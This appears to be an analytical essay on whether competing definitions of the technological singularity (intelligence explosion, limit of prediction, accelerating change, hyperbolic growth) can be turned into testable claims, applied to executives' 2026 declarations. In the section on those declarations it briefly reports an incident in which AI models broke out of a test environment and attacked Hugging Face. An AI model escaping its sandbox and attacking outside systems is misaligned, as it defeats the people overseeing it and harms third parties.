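# Can rival definitions of the technological singularity be tested?

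## What people mean by a technological singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical break in history caused by technology, usually by machines more intelligent than people. In 2026 several heads of technology companies said that it had arrived, among them Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe. Their statements, which Kahn (2026) collected in *Welcome to the singularity* for the magazine *Fortune*, share no definition. The Stripe founders called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked" in the same letter where they used it, while Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, meant scientific progress too fast for people to keep up with.

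The confusion is much older than these statements. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings in the literature. Some concern machines that make themselves smarter, while others concern technology in general or the limits of forecasting. In one, the singularity is the moment when growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, which is nearly the reverse of what most people expect.

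The choice of definition matters because the same facts can satisfy one and fail another. Suppose that next year AI systems did most of the work of designing their successors, while forecasters went on predicting prices, elections and inventions about as well as they do now. Someone who defines the singularity as self-improving machines could make a decent case that it had begun, but someone who defines it as the end of prediction could not.

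### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving well. The function 1/x has one at zero, where its value goes to infinity. The absolute value of x has a weaker kind at zero, where its graph has a corner and therefore no slope, but nothing becomes infinite. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who made the term popular, had the weaker sense in mind. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained the mathematical analogy as the loss of some regularity and added that nothing need become infinite. Sandberg complains that many people nevertheless assume a mathematical infinity and then dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

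The other half of the metaphor comes from physics. A black hole has a gravitational singularity at its centre, where density and the curvature of space-time become infinite in the equations, so the equations no longer describe anything. The singularity is surrounded by a boundary called the event horizon. No light escapes from inside it, so nobody outside can see what happens there. *Introducing the black hole* (Ruffini and Wheeler, 1971) describes an observer who follows the collapsing matter inwards. Once he has crossed the horizon, no force can hold him back, and the final collapse comes a finite time later.

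In a black hole, the singularity is where the theory fails, and the event horizon is the boundary beyond which an outside observer can't see. Writers on technology have tended to use the word "singularity" but describe an event horizon. According to Elon University's page on Vinge, he said he chose the word because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point", which describes a horizon. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) says that the event horizon explains the idea best.

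The oldest known use of "singularity" for human history is in a sentence by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958) is a memoir of his friend, one of the founders of computing, who had died the year before. In it, Ulam recalled a conversation they had about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

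Later writers have read more into this sentence than it supports. Eden credits von Neumann himself with forecasting the singularity. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) adds an "alleged" definition, about progress becoming incomprehensibly rapid and complicated, which does not appear in Ulam's passage. Ulam put no quotation marks around the sentence, although he did put them around a remark of von Neumann's just before it. He did not date the conversation or say which of the two men came up with the word. In a letter to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described the first draft as "written in haste", though with time left for corrections. The word is probably best treated as Ulam's summary of something the two men discussed.

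Their meaning is a little easier to guess. On the next page Ulam says that von Neumann's enormous knowledge of history shaped his expectations of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation". Mathematicians use analytic continuation to extend a function beyond the region where they first defined it, and a singularity is a point that the extension cannot simply pass through. Ulam does not connect the two remarks, but together they suggest a point in history beyond which nobody could project the future from the past.

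The famous sentence does not mention intelligent machines, and the remark just before it concerns von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, wrote that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity.

Vinge had attached the word to machine intelligence ten years earlier, in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. Sandberg credits the 1993 essay with coining the term, but Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, calls the *Omni* piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

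### Four families of definition

Sandberg sorted most of his nine meanings into three main groups: the intelligence explosion, the limit of prediction and accelerating change. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist, had already arrived at the same three. A fourth meaning is growth that reaches infinity at a particular date. Sandberg thinks few people, if any, believe in it literally, but several respectable models of population and the economy produce it. It is the only one of the four in which "singularity" has its strict mathematical sense.

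The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who never used the word "singularity". In 1965 he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still.

Vinge thought the important consequence was that people would no longer be able to foresee events. He argued in 1983 and again in 1993 that once minds greater than human ones drive progress, the models people use to think about the future stop working. Besides AI, he allowed that such minds could come from computer networks that "wake up", people closely joined to computers, or biological improvement of the brain.

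The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to its largest audience with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Danaylov quotes his definition of the singularity as "a future period" of technological change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil bases his argument on trends, mainly the steady exponential growth of computing power, which he extrapolates to get his dates.

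Growth to infinity needs a little arithmetic. Exponential growth proceeds at a constant percentage a year, so each doubling takes as long as the last one, and the total is finite at every date. Now suppose that an economy takes 20 years to double, then 10, then 5, and so on. The doublings never run out, yet 20 + 10 + 5 + … adds up to only 40 years, so on paper the economy is infinite in year 40. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Sandberg gives a general formula for the growth of knowledge X,

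X′(t) = g·X(t)^φ

where X′ is the speed of growth and g a positive constant. If the exponent φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If φ is greater than 1, even slightly, X reaches infinity at a finite date (the economy with halving doubling times is the case φ = 2). Nobody expects an infinite quantity of anything. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom Sandberg quotes, read the infinity as a warning that the system will change its behaviour before it gets there.

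| Family | What happens | Intelligence required | Date given | Event or period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion (Good, 1965) | Machines design better machines, each generation helping the next | A machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity | More likely than not before 2000 | An event, the first such machine, which sets off a process |
| Limit of prediction (Vinge, 1983 and 1993) | People can no longer foresee or understand what comes next | Greater than human, in machines or in enhanced people | Between 2005 and 2030 | A point |
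| Accelerating change (Kurzweil, 2005) | Technology changes so fast that it transforms human life for good | None in the definition itself | 2045 | A period |
| Growth to infinity (population and economic models) | A growth formula reaches infinity | None | Whatever date the fitted curve gives | A point on the curve |

The column on intelligence doesn't show that Kurzweil's definition can be read in two ways. As Danaylov quotes it, the definition specifies a speed of change and no level of intelligence, but Kahn understands Kurzweil to mean the moment when AI exceeds the collective intelligence of humanity. Vinge's bar is far lower, since a machine slightly smarter than one person would be enough. On Kahn's reading, Kurzweil and Vinge could therefore agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree over whether the singularity had come.

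Yudkowsky saw a deeper conflict. Each of his three schools makes a modest claim and a strong one. The modest claims are compatible: change is speeding up, smarter minds would make for a stranger world, and intelligence can be used to increase intelligence, but the strong claims contradict each other. A forecaster who extends the present curve of computing power past the first smarter-than-human machine to get a figure for 2099 contradicts Vinge, who held that nobody can say what happens after that machine. The forecaster also contradicts Good's followers, who expect progress to leave the old curve once the minds behind it run at the speed of transistors.

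Eden disagrees that the accounts are so far apart. He thinks all careful versions of a singularity by the middle of this century combine superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity, meaning a turning point after which the old measures and expectations fail. This description fits Good and Vinge well enough, but it fits the growth models less well, because they can reach infinity without superintelligence. Ulam's sentence doesn't mention superintelligence either. Accounts that share Eden's three features still divide between a singularity of artificial minds, which writers mostly fear, and one of enhanced human beings, which they mostly hope for. Eden thinks this split has caused endless confusion.

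Whether the singularity is an event or a period also remains unsettled. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) allowed for both with the phrase "an event or phase" in *Singularity Hypotheses*, an overview that opens a collection of essays by supporters and critics. The distinction matters because the singularity can have "begun" only if it is a period, and saying that it has begun claims much less than saying that it has happened.

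### AGI, superintelligence and the passage between them

Four more terms recur in almost every version. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is well beyond that. In a 1997 passage that Danaylov reproduces, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including science, general wisdom and social skills. A program that is unbeatable at chess or better than every mathematician does not qualify if it performs poorly at everything else.

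Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help build better successors, which then do the same. People often equate it with an intelligence explosion, but it is the mechanism behind one and can die out before an explosion occurs. Yudkowsky borrows the condition for an explosion from nuclear physics: each improvement must lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is only 0.9, the total, including the first improvement, is ten (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), and the process dies out. If the average is above one, the process keeps growing until it reaches some physical limit. An AI company can therefore report truthfully that its systems help build their successors even when they are nowhere near an explosion.

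Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and writers describe it by how long it takes. In a 2005 talk, Vinge said a hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning signs. A soft takeoff, he said, would last years, and people might still be arguing about exactly when it began and ended. If he is right, the disagreement in 2026 over whether takeoff has started is very weak evidence either way, because people would argue about that during either a soft takeoff or a mere boom.

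The word "singularity" has so many meanings that some researchers have grown wary of it. Muehlhauser (2012), writing with Anna Salamon, began a chapter on the intelligence explosion by explaining which claims associated with the word the chapter would not defend. That seems sensible, because a definition alone cannot be true or false. One early definition called the fastest moment of technological growth the singularity, and Yudkowsky complained that nothing followed from that definition. Only a claim built on a definition can be proved wrong, for example the claim that machines will pass a stated level by a stated year and that progress will then speed up. Which of the four families make such claims, and how well have those claims held up when checked?

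Science-fiction writers may have originated the idea of a singularity, or they may have taken it from scientists and made it famous. The answer may differ among the four families. Vinge wrote novels, and in the *Omni* piece he said that the singularity already troubled a number of science-fiction writers because it stopped them from imagining a believable far future. But Good was a statistician, and Ulam and von Neumann were mathematicians talking about the history of technology.

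## What it takes to test a definition

A definition is a decision about how to use a word, so it can be useful or useless but not true or false. One of the nine meanings Sandberg collected puts the singularity at the moment when growth stops speeding up, and he describes D. J. LePoire's attempt to find that moment in physics. LePoire assigned results to subfields such as optics and quantum mechanics, found that progress in each roughly followed an S-shaped curve, and combined these into a curve for all of physics. Growth on that curve stops speeding up at its midpoint, 1925, so by this definition the singularity in physics happened about a century ago. No experiment could show that this is the wrong meaning of the word, although a historian could show that LePoire had misdated the results or that physics has sped up since.

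Tests apply to claims built on a definition. A full claim about the singularity has three parts: the event will happen, it will happen by some date, and a particular mechanism will bring it about. These parts can fail separately. Suppose machines went from human level to far beyond it in the 2040s because companies bought ever more chips, rather than because machines designed their successors. The event would have happened, but the date Vinge gave and the mechanism Good described would be wrong.

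### Claims that can fail

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that a scientific claim has to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be false. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because one black swan would refute it. Popper pointed out that a claim of existence, such as "there is a white raven", can be proved by a single white raven but can't be disproved by any number of black ones.

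If the singularity happened, it would confirm the claim that it "will happen some day", but no amount of waiting could refute the claim, because it sets no deadline. If nothing has happened by 2100, or by 3000, believers can still expect it later. This doesn't make the claim silly.

A deadline makes a prediction testable. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, recalled saying in 1993 that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and he kept to that schedule. His forecast could therefore prove wrong in either direction. He also called the singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic" outcome, so the forecast would not count as a miss if a nuclear war in 2029 prevented it. That exception does little harm because everyone could see whether it applied. An exception such as "unless progress slows down" would be much worse, since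 it would excuse any miss.

A conditional claim of the form "if X, then Y within n years" is more useful when nobody knows when X will happen. A good example in Sandberg's survey is a model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. It counts the years from when machines reach roughly human ability at solving problems in science or industry. From then on, money buys machine researchers. Computing power per dollar doubles every four years at first, and the doubling time shrinks in proportion as the combined community of human and machine researchers grows. If the yearly budget at the start would buy as many machine researchers as there are human ones, the formula reaches infinity between four and five years later. A tenth of that budget gives about 11 years, and a hundredth gives about 21. Nobody should expect infinite computing power, but people could check the early part of the curve, where computing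 should get cheaper faster than before and the speed-up should follow the number of machine researchers.

Conditionals have a weakness too. Until X happens they forbid nothing, and if X is vague, their defenders can always say that it hasn't happened yet. Both X and Y therefore need operational definitions, that is, definitions in which a measurement decides whether the term applies. (The idea comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who argued in 1927 that the meaning of "length" lies in the operations by which people measure it.)

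Recursive self-improvement looks like a promising X. In *AI singularity explained* (*Business Standard*, July 2026), Shivam calls it a threshold that people can check in principle, because a system is either improving its own successor without human direction or it isn't. I don't think it is that simple. Interviewed for TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026), Steven Boykey Sidley, a partner at Bridge Capital, said that Anthropic's model Claude would design and write the next Claude, with human oversight "only at the edges", and concluded that the singularity had started. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at Wits University in Johannesburg, accepted the same criterion but rejected Sidley's conclusion. The criterion could not settle their disagreement because it doesn't put a number on how much of the work machines have to do, or on how much oversight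 still counts as "at the edges".

### Five questions

Someone who wants to test a claim about the singularity should be able to answer these:

1. What do we observe? It could be a price, a growth rate, a test score or the share of research that machines do. "Intelligence" and "change" are too broad.
2. What value counts?
3. By when? The answer can be a date or a number of years after some other event.
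4. What result would refute the claim?
5. What result would favour it over a rival?

People most often neglect the fifth requirement, that the evidence should help distinguish between rival views. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, agreed in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that AI is slowly becoming the main means of improving AI. But he added that using tools to make better tools "is as old as the flint and iron age". A believer in the intelligence explosion expects AI to write code for its successors, and so does someone who thinks AI is only an excellent tool, so observing this does little to distinguish the two views. Evidence on whether each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of similar size would be far more useful.

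Rival growth curves can also look alike for a long time. Sandberg takes two formulas from work by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who was exploring how knowledge X might grow if it sped up the computers that produce it:

X′ = (1 + log X)·X, with the solution X = exp(eᵗ − 1)

X′ = (1 + log² X)·X, with the solution X = exp(tan t)

Both curves start from 1 at time zero. The first grows extremely fast but stays finite at every date, while the second reaches infinity when t is about 1.57. At t = 1 the first has reached about 5.6 and the second only about 4.7, so the curve heading for infinity is behind. At t = 1.5 the first is at about 33 and the second at about 1.3 million. An analyst with data only up to t = 1 might well choose the wrong curve, and would need good measurements to choose the right one.

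Even perfect records of past growth would do little to test two of the four families of definitions, the intelligence explosion and the limit of prediction. Sandberg thinks such data can probably neither support nor dispute them. Fitting a curve to history assumes that the singularity is part of a process already under way. Good and Vinge, however, made claims about what would follow the arrival of a new kind of mind, and centuries of smooth growth beforehand would be consistent with both their claims.

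### Is there one hypothesis or several?

Yudkowsky denies that the families are different descriptions of one event. He calls them Accelerating Change, Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion, and objects to people who mash them into "Singularity paste". If he is right, a single test may not work for all of them.

The strong claims of Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion contradict smooth extrapolation, and they also contradict each other about what people can know. According to Event Horizon, nobody can predict where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, will move without playing at its level, so the future after smarter-than-human minds is absolutely unpredictable. But Intelligence Explosion predicts that in this future, intelligence will rise rapidly until it reaches physical limits. The chess example also suggests a way to reconcile them, because a poor player who can't foresee Deep Blue's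 moves can still predict with some confidence that it will win. The two schools are compatible if only the moves are unpredictable and the result is not, but Event Horizon must then give up its claim of absolute unpredictability.

These contradictions help anyone designing a test, because they supply answers to the fifth question. If a smarter-than-human machine appeared and computing power stayed on its old curve for the next ten years, that would favour Accelerating Change and count against the other two schools. If computing power rose above the old curve instead, that would favour Intelligence Explosion and count against Accelerating Change. The modest claims don't supply such answers, because they are compatible and none of them comes with a date.

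Eden writes that by 2009 his inquiry had stalled because nobody could tell which arguments the critics were attacking. He eventually settled on a formula of three elements, acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, which he thinks all careful accounts share. The formula seems well suited to testing, since a claim that three things will occur together fails if any one of them is missing.

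The first question, what we observe, is already difficult, because two writers could agree on the words "acceleration", "discontinuity" and "superintelligence" and still have no observation in common. In Eden's list, "acceleration" may refer to intelligence, computing power per dollar, economic growth, the total output of goods and services, or the density of energy flowing through a system. Computing power could easily soar while the economy grows slowly. "Discontinuity" may last a few hours or several decades. "Superintelligence" may belong to machines or to enhanced people.

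There are also accounts with two of the three features and not the third:

- The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity. On a cosmic scale, he argues, machine minds would be no more important than earlier steps towards complexity.
- Johansen and Sornette found acceleration in population and financial data and expected an irreversible end to the present era, but their curves contain no superintelligence.
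- In a model that Sandberg calls linear takeover, machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year, starting far below ours. People notice little until it passes through the narrow human range and leaves us behind. The result is superintelligence and an apparent jump, without any acceleration in the underlying progress.

Philosophers call this pattern a family resemblance, meaning that the members overlap without all sharing one set of features. Eden could reply that none of the three is a careful account of a singularity by mid-century, and he does treat Chaisson as a critic. But if an account must contain all three features to count as careful, the selection guarantees that careful accounts agree. Eden's formula seems to me a sensible checklist for sorting theories, but it doesn't make them a single hypothesis, because each theory still needs its own measurements and deadline.

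### An invented history to 2040

A made-up example shows the difference this makes. Suppose that in 2031 a company builds an AI system that does scientific research better than any person in every field, including AI. From then until 2040, the world economy grows by a steady 4% a year, and forecasts stay as accurate as they were in 2026. Has there been a singularity?

| Definition | Verdict in 2040 | What decides it |
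|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Undecided | We don't know how fast the system's successors improved |
| Limit of prediction | No, if the loss of foresight defines it | Forecasts are as good as ever |
| Accelerating change | Too early to say | Kurzweil's date is 2045, and "transformed" has no agreed measure |
| Growth to infinity | No | Output is finite, and the growth rate has not risen |

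Good required a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. A system that is superhuman only at research falls short, though it does have designing machines, the one skill his argument relies on. If each successor took as long to build as the one before and was only slightly better, there was no intelligence explosion. The steady economy doesn't show whether one occurred, because much better AI could exist for years before factories and hospitals made full use of it.

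Vinge's definition gives two answers because he described both a cause and a consequence. If skill at research is enough to count as greater-than-human intelligence, the cause occurred in 2031, a year after the period he predicted. The consequence, that people's models of the future stop working, did not occur. A defender of the definition might object that a steady economy is easy to forecast and that nobody foresaw what the machine would discover. This objection would be much stronger if the defender had named those questions in advance than if they thought of them in 2040.

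Growth of 4% a year is exponential, as is growth at any constant percentage, so anyone who took exponential growth of output as the sign of a singularity would have to conclude that an ordinary economy is in one. This is awkward for the accelerating-change definition, though Kurzweil's argument relies mainly on computing power, which the invented history doesn't cover.

Definitions that predict growth to infinity are the only family that can be tested mostly by arithmetic. In Sandberg's general formula with φ = 2, the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, so an economy growing at 4% in 2031 would be growing at 6.25% by 2040 and would reach infinity in 2056. Nine years of steady 4% growth would refute that curve. The same nine years would be much weaker evidence against a curve with φ = 1.1, which would reach infinity around 2281. Its growth rate would have risen only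 to about 4.15% by 2040, and errors in economic statistics could easily hide that difference. A hyperbolic theory is therefore testable within a decade only if its author commits to an exponent or a date.

### The declarations of 2026

The claims that technology executives made in 2026 come out of the five questions badly, though not all for the same reason.

Musk's claim was the least detailed. Kahn quotes him as saying in January that "we have entered the singularity", and on 22 July he posted much the same on X. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, explains that Musk was responding to a post about recent advances in AI, including an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A claim about the present has the advantage that nobody has to wait to test it, but Musk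 gave no measurement or threshold, so it isn't clear what to check.

The attack on Hugging Face cannot by itself settle whether the singularity has arrived, because commentators judge it by different criteria. James Barrat, who has long written about the dangers of AI, told *Business Insider* that the breach showed AI had "slipped from our control", and agreed with Altman that the singularity had arrived. Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group disagreed, but named what would change his verdict. He told *Fortune* that loss of control was only half of what he would require. The AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, and "that didn't happen at all".

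Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said instead that AGI had effectively arrived, speaking on Lex Fridman's podcast on 23 March. *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"* (Duprey, 2026) reports that he repeated the claim on X in September in response to OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra, so it is hard to tell when he thinks AGI arrived. Shivam is probably mistaken in listing Huang among the executives who invoked the singularity. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* puts him among the sceptics, since he dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as "made up". Huang has also said that no researcher has any reasonable ability to build a "god AI", which TechRadar's *'Don't be a doomer'* describes as a system with a full understanding of human language, molecules, proteins and physics. By AGI he evidently means something much more modest. Even if he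 is right that it has arrived, he has claimed at most that AI has reached a milestone on the way to three of Eden's features, not that any of them is here.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more careful. In May he said that humanity stood "in the foothills of the singularity", and he described the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal. The first remark implies a definite claim, that the singularity hasn't happened yet, but he didn't say how far off it is. If it still hasn't happened by 2040, he can say that it lies further ahead.

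On the *Relentless* podcast, published on 25 July 2026, Altman said "We are now, like, in the singularity" and "This is the moment". According to a fuller account of the interview in The Indian Express, *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he also said that AI had followed an exponential curve with no single tipping point. His June 2025 blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, opened boldly ("We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started") but became more cautious further down. He wrote that AI tools were helping to build better AI, but that this was not the same as a system autonomously updating its own code. He called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and described superintelligence as close but not yet here.

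On Eden's checklist, Altman therefore claimed acceleration and expected superintelligence soon, but he denied discontinuity. He wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit", along "one smooth curve". He borrowed the term "event horizon" from the school that thinks the future unforeseeable, yet he forecast that systems capable of novel insights would "likely" arrive in 2026 and that robots able to do tasks in the real world "may" arrive in 2027. The Indian Express reported the second forecast as robots being commonplace by 2027, which Altman did not write.

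Altman's forecast for 2026 has done well. In July, mathematicians checked a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for decades. Anthropic's model Fable 5 had helped to find the counterexample. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers that an unreleased model had generated. These results are better evidence of Altman's skill as a forecaster than of a singularity, because someone who expected AI to improve quickly without an intelligence explosion would have made the same forecast. His forecast about robots can't fail, because "may" allows for either outcome.

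Altman also wrote in his post that if AI squeezes ten years of research into one year, or even one month, the pace of progress will "obviously be quite different". This can't be tested, because a decade of research in a year is by definition a different pace of progress, so no observation could confirm the first half of the claim and refute the second. A version worth testing would be that if machines do most AI research by a certain year, progress on some fixed measure will triple within two years of that date.

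Altman's gradual picture is also hard to test because both amazement and boredom would fit it. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that each new capability could count as another sign that the transformation has arrived. Boredom could count too, because Altman wrote that in a singularity "wonders become routine". Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that an exponential curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind from *every* point on it, so the feeling of standing at a critical moment is no evidence of one. Altman had made the same observation in his post, as a reason to expect that living through the transformation would feel manageable.

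Seth concludes that people will recognise the singularity only in hindsight. Bostrom similarly compared it to crossing the event horizon of a black hole without noticing anything. If they are right, we can learn very little from what executives feel in 2026, but a test is still possible if somebody writes down beforehand what to look for. Altman came close to doing this when he said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, took this as a sign that not even Altman believed AI had reached the threshold. Unlike the podcast remark, Altman's statement has a date and something to measure, but "significant" still needs a number.

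The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained most directly about the lack of definitions. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, posted in the days after Altman's interview, he wrote that as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the term and nobody but him had even asked. He was largely right at the time, although Clark offered a definition in October. Marcus then tried several definitions: growth beyond human control, people merging with computers, the end of foresight, and Good's ultraintelligent machine. He found that none of them applied.

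Marcus mentions that companies are rehiring staff, but none of those four definitions mentions employment. His evidence on foresight is little more than an entrepreneur's post on X. His case against Good's version is much better because it includes a threshold. He has a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about ten tasks that AI should be able to do if it equals the best human experts, such as writing Oscar-worthy screenplays and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. By his count, AI could do no more than two of them in July 2026. The tasks and the count are open to dispute, and an AI that managed all ten might still fall short of Good's machine. But Marcus also says that no singularity will come this decade, so he has given his opponents a list of tasks and a deadline.

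## How much intelligence counts, and whether it can be measured

Marcus judged the declarations of 2026 by the standard of the best human experts. Other writers set the threshold well below or far above that level, and much of the difference comes from a few small words in their definitions.

Good's ultraintelligent machine, in the wording that Vinge quotes, "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". "Any man however clever" means that the machine has to beat the best person at each activity, and "all" means that a single failure disqualifies it. A machine that outdid every physicist and every novelist but lost to the best poker players would not count. "Far" rules out a narrow win, though the definition specifies no margin.

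Vinge's own threshold is only "greater than human intelligence", without the qualifiers "far" or "all". He distinguished two grades of it. A human-equivalent mind running, say, a million times faster has what he called weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity means a better mind as well as a faster one, and he doubted that speed could make up for the difference. For example, he did not expect a dog's mind running at very high speed to reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life.

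Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Greatly" is as vague as Good's "far", but an intellect could fall short in a few domains and still meet Bostrom's definition, because it says "virtually all" where Good's says "all".

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicts that the machine intelligence created in 2045 will be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today", where "today" means 2005. This figure is for the whole world's production in a year, so many modest machines could reach it together. He also gives a second criterion, that technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced people to follow, and the two may not be met in the same year. According to the publisher's description of a later book by Kurzweil, people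 who connect their brains to AI will enhance their intelligence "a millionfold" by 2045.

Four invented systems pass and fail these thresholds in different combinations:

| System | Good | Vinge | Bostrom | Kurzweil's billionfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An average human mind running a million times faster | Probably not, if some insights need more than time | Yes, weakly | Depends on whether speed is enough | No, it equals about a million people |
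| An engineer with a brain implant, slightly cleverer than anyone else alive | No | Yes | No | No |
| A machine far better than everyone at everything except humour | No | Yes | Yes | Only with enough hardware |
| A year's output of chips, a billion times the capacity of all human brains, doing nothing but weather forecasts | No | No | No | Yes, if only hardware counts |

### A billion times what?

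The phrase "a billion times more intelligent" has no meaning on the most familiar scale of intelligence, IQ, because IQ has no unit that can be multiplied. An IQ score is a person's rank in the population, converted to a number. Test makers set the average at 100 and spread the scores so that about two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. Someone who scores 140 ranks far above someone who scores 70 but is not twice as intelligent, because the scale has no true zero. On the usual bell curve, only one person in a billion reaches 190, so in a world of about eight billion people, nobody would be expected to score much above 195. Eden similarly concludes that IQ becomes meaningless for minds orders of magnitude more intelligent than ours.

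Vinge noticed a different weakness in 1993. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably already get the maximum score on any written intelligence test in existence. A close enough partnership between person and computer was one of his four routes to the singularity, yet he didn't expect the singularity before 2005. He evidently didn't think a perfect score on such a test was enough.

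Kurzweil avoids the trouble with IQ by counting calculations per second, which have both a unit and a zero. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he gets from there to 2045:

1. One human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and all living people together about 10²⁶.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The world spends $1 trillion a year on computing, which is a billion times as much, so each year's new computers add about 10²⁶. They match humanity.
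3. In the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶. The same trillion dollars now buys 10³⁵, a billion times the human total.

Kahn's version of Kurzweil, in which the singularity comes when AI exceeds the collective intelligence of humanity, fits the second step better than the third. But Kurzweil says the early 2030s will not be the singularity, because our intelligence will not yet have expanded profoundly enough. AI Impacts finds it unclear why, if machines equal to all of humanity wouldn't transform the world, a billion times as much hardware should be the amount that would. The calculation also compares the computers made in one year with all the brains alive, when it should compare the total stock of each, though this matters little if computers last only a few years.

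The bigger problem is that calculations per second measure hardware. Kurzweil estimates in his own book that the atoms in a one-kilogram stone, as they move and share electrons, perform about 10⁴² calculations per second. That raw count is ten million times the threshold for 2045. Kurzweil would rightly reply that the stone's calculations are random and that only useful ones count. But judging how much of a computer's work is useful requires a measure of what the work achieves, which calculations per second don't provide. He agrees elsewhere that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" and that the software of intelligence matters even more.

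Even estimates of one brain's computing power are very uncertain. Vinge reports that at a workshop in August 1992, a minority of the participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of 1,000 of the human brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the computers might have fallen short by a factor of ten billion. The two estimates differ by a factor of ten million, or about 23 years of progress if computing power per dollar doubles about once a year, as Kurzweil says.

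A more ambitious approach is to define intelligence itself mathematically. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did so in 2007 with a measure they called universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the system under test, and μ is an environment in which it can earn rewards. V is the system's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate, and simpler environments get more weight.

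This scale has a zero, so multiples of a score make sense. The weights add up to no more than 1, so no system can score above 1. A machine could be a billion times as intelligent as a person only if the person scored a billionth or less. Nobody can work out whether a person scores that low, because no program can compute K for every environment. Eden liked how the measure ties intelligence to the environments a system faces, but in 2016 he wrote that nobody had yet tested it empirically and that it had not made "artificial intelligence" any clearer in practical terms.

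### Many ladders

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, think it makes no sense to ask whether people or AI systems are more intelligent. *The Week* quotes their argument that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". AI already vastly exceeds people at some tasks and is "hopeless" at others that any child can do. Riemer and Peter say we imagine a mind catching up with ours because the systems talk like us. One gap, Bostrom told *Business Insider*, is that current AI can't go on learning from experience, so working with it is like having a brilliant and well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

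Uneven abilities don't produce a single ranking of intelligence. If an AI system is better than a nurse at proving theorems but worse at calming a frightened patient, neither is more intelligent until somebody decides how much each skill counts, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

The objection seriously weakens two of the four thresholds. Vinge's looks the easiest to reach but is the hardest to apply, because "greater than human intelligence" has no clear meaning for a machine that is better than people at some things and worse at others. Kurzweil's multiple requires a scale with equal units. Good's definition doesn't need a scale, because a machine that beats the best person at every activity comes out ahead however the activities are weighted. Bostrom's "virtually all" is nearly as safe from the objection. The drawback of Good's threshold is that a machine may change the world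 long before reaching it.

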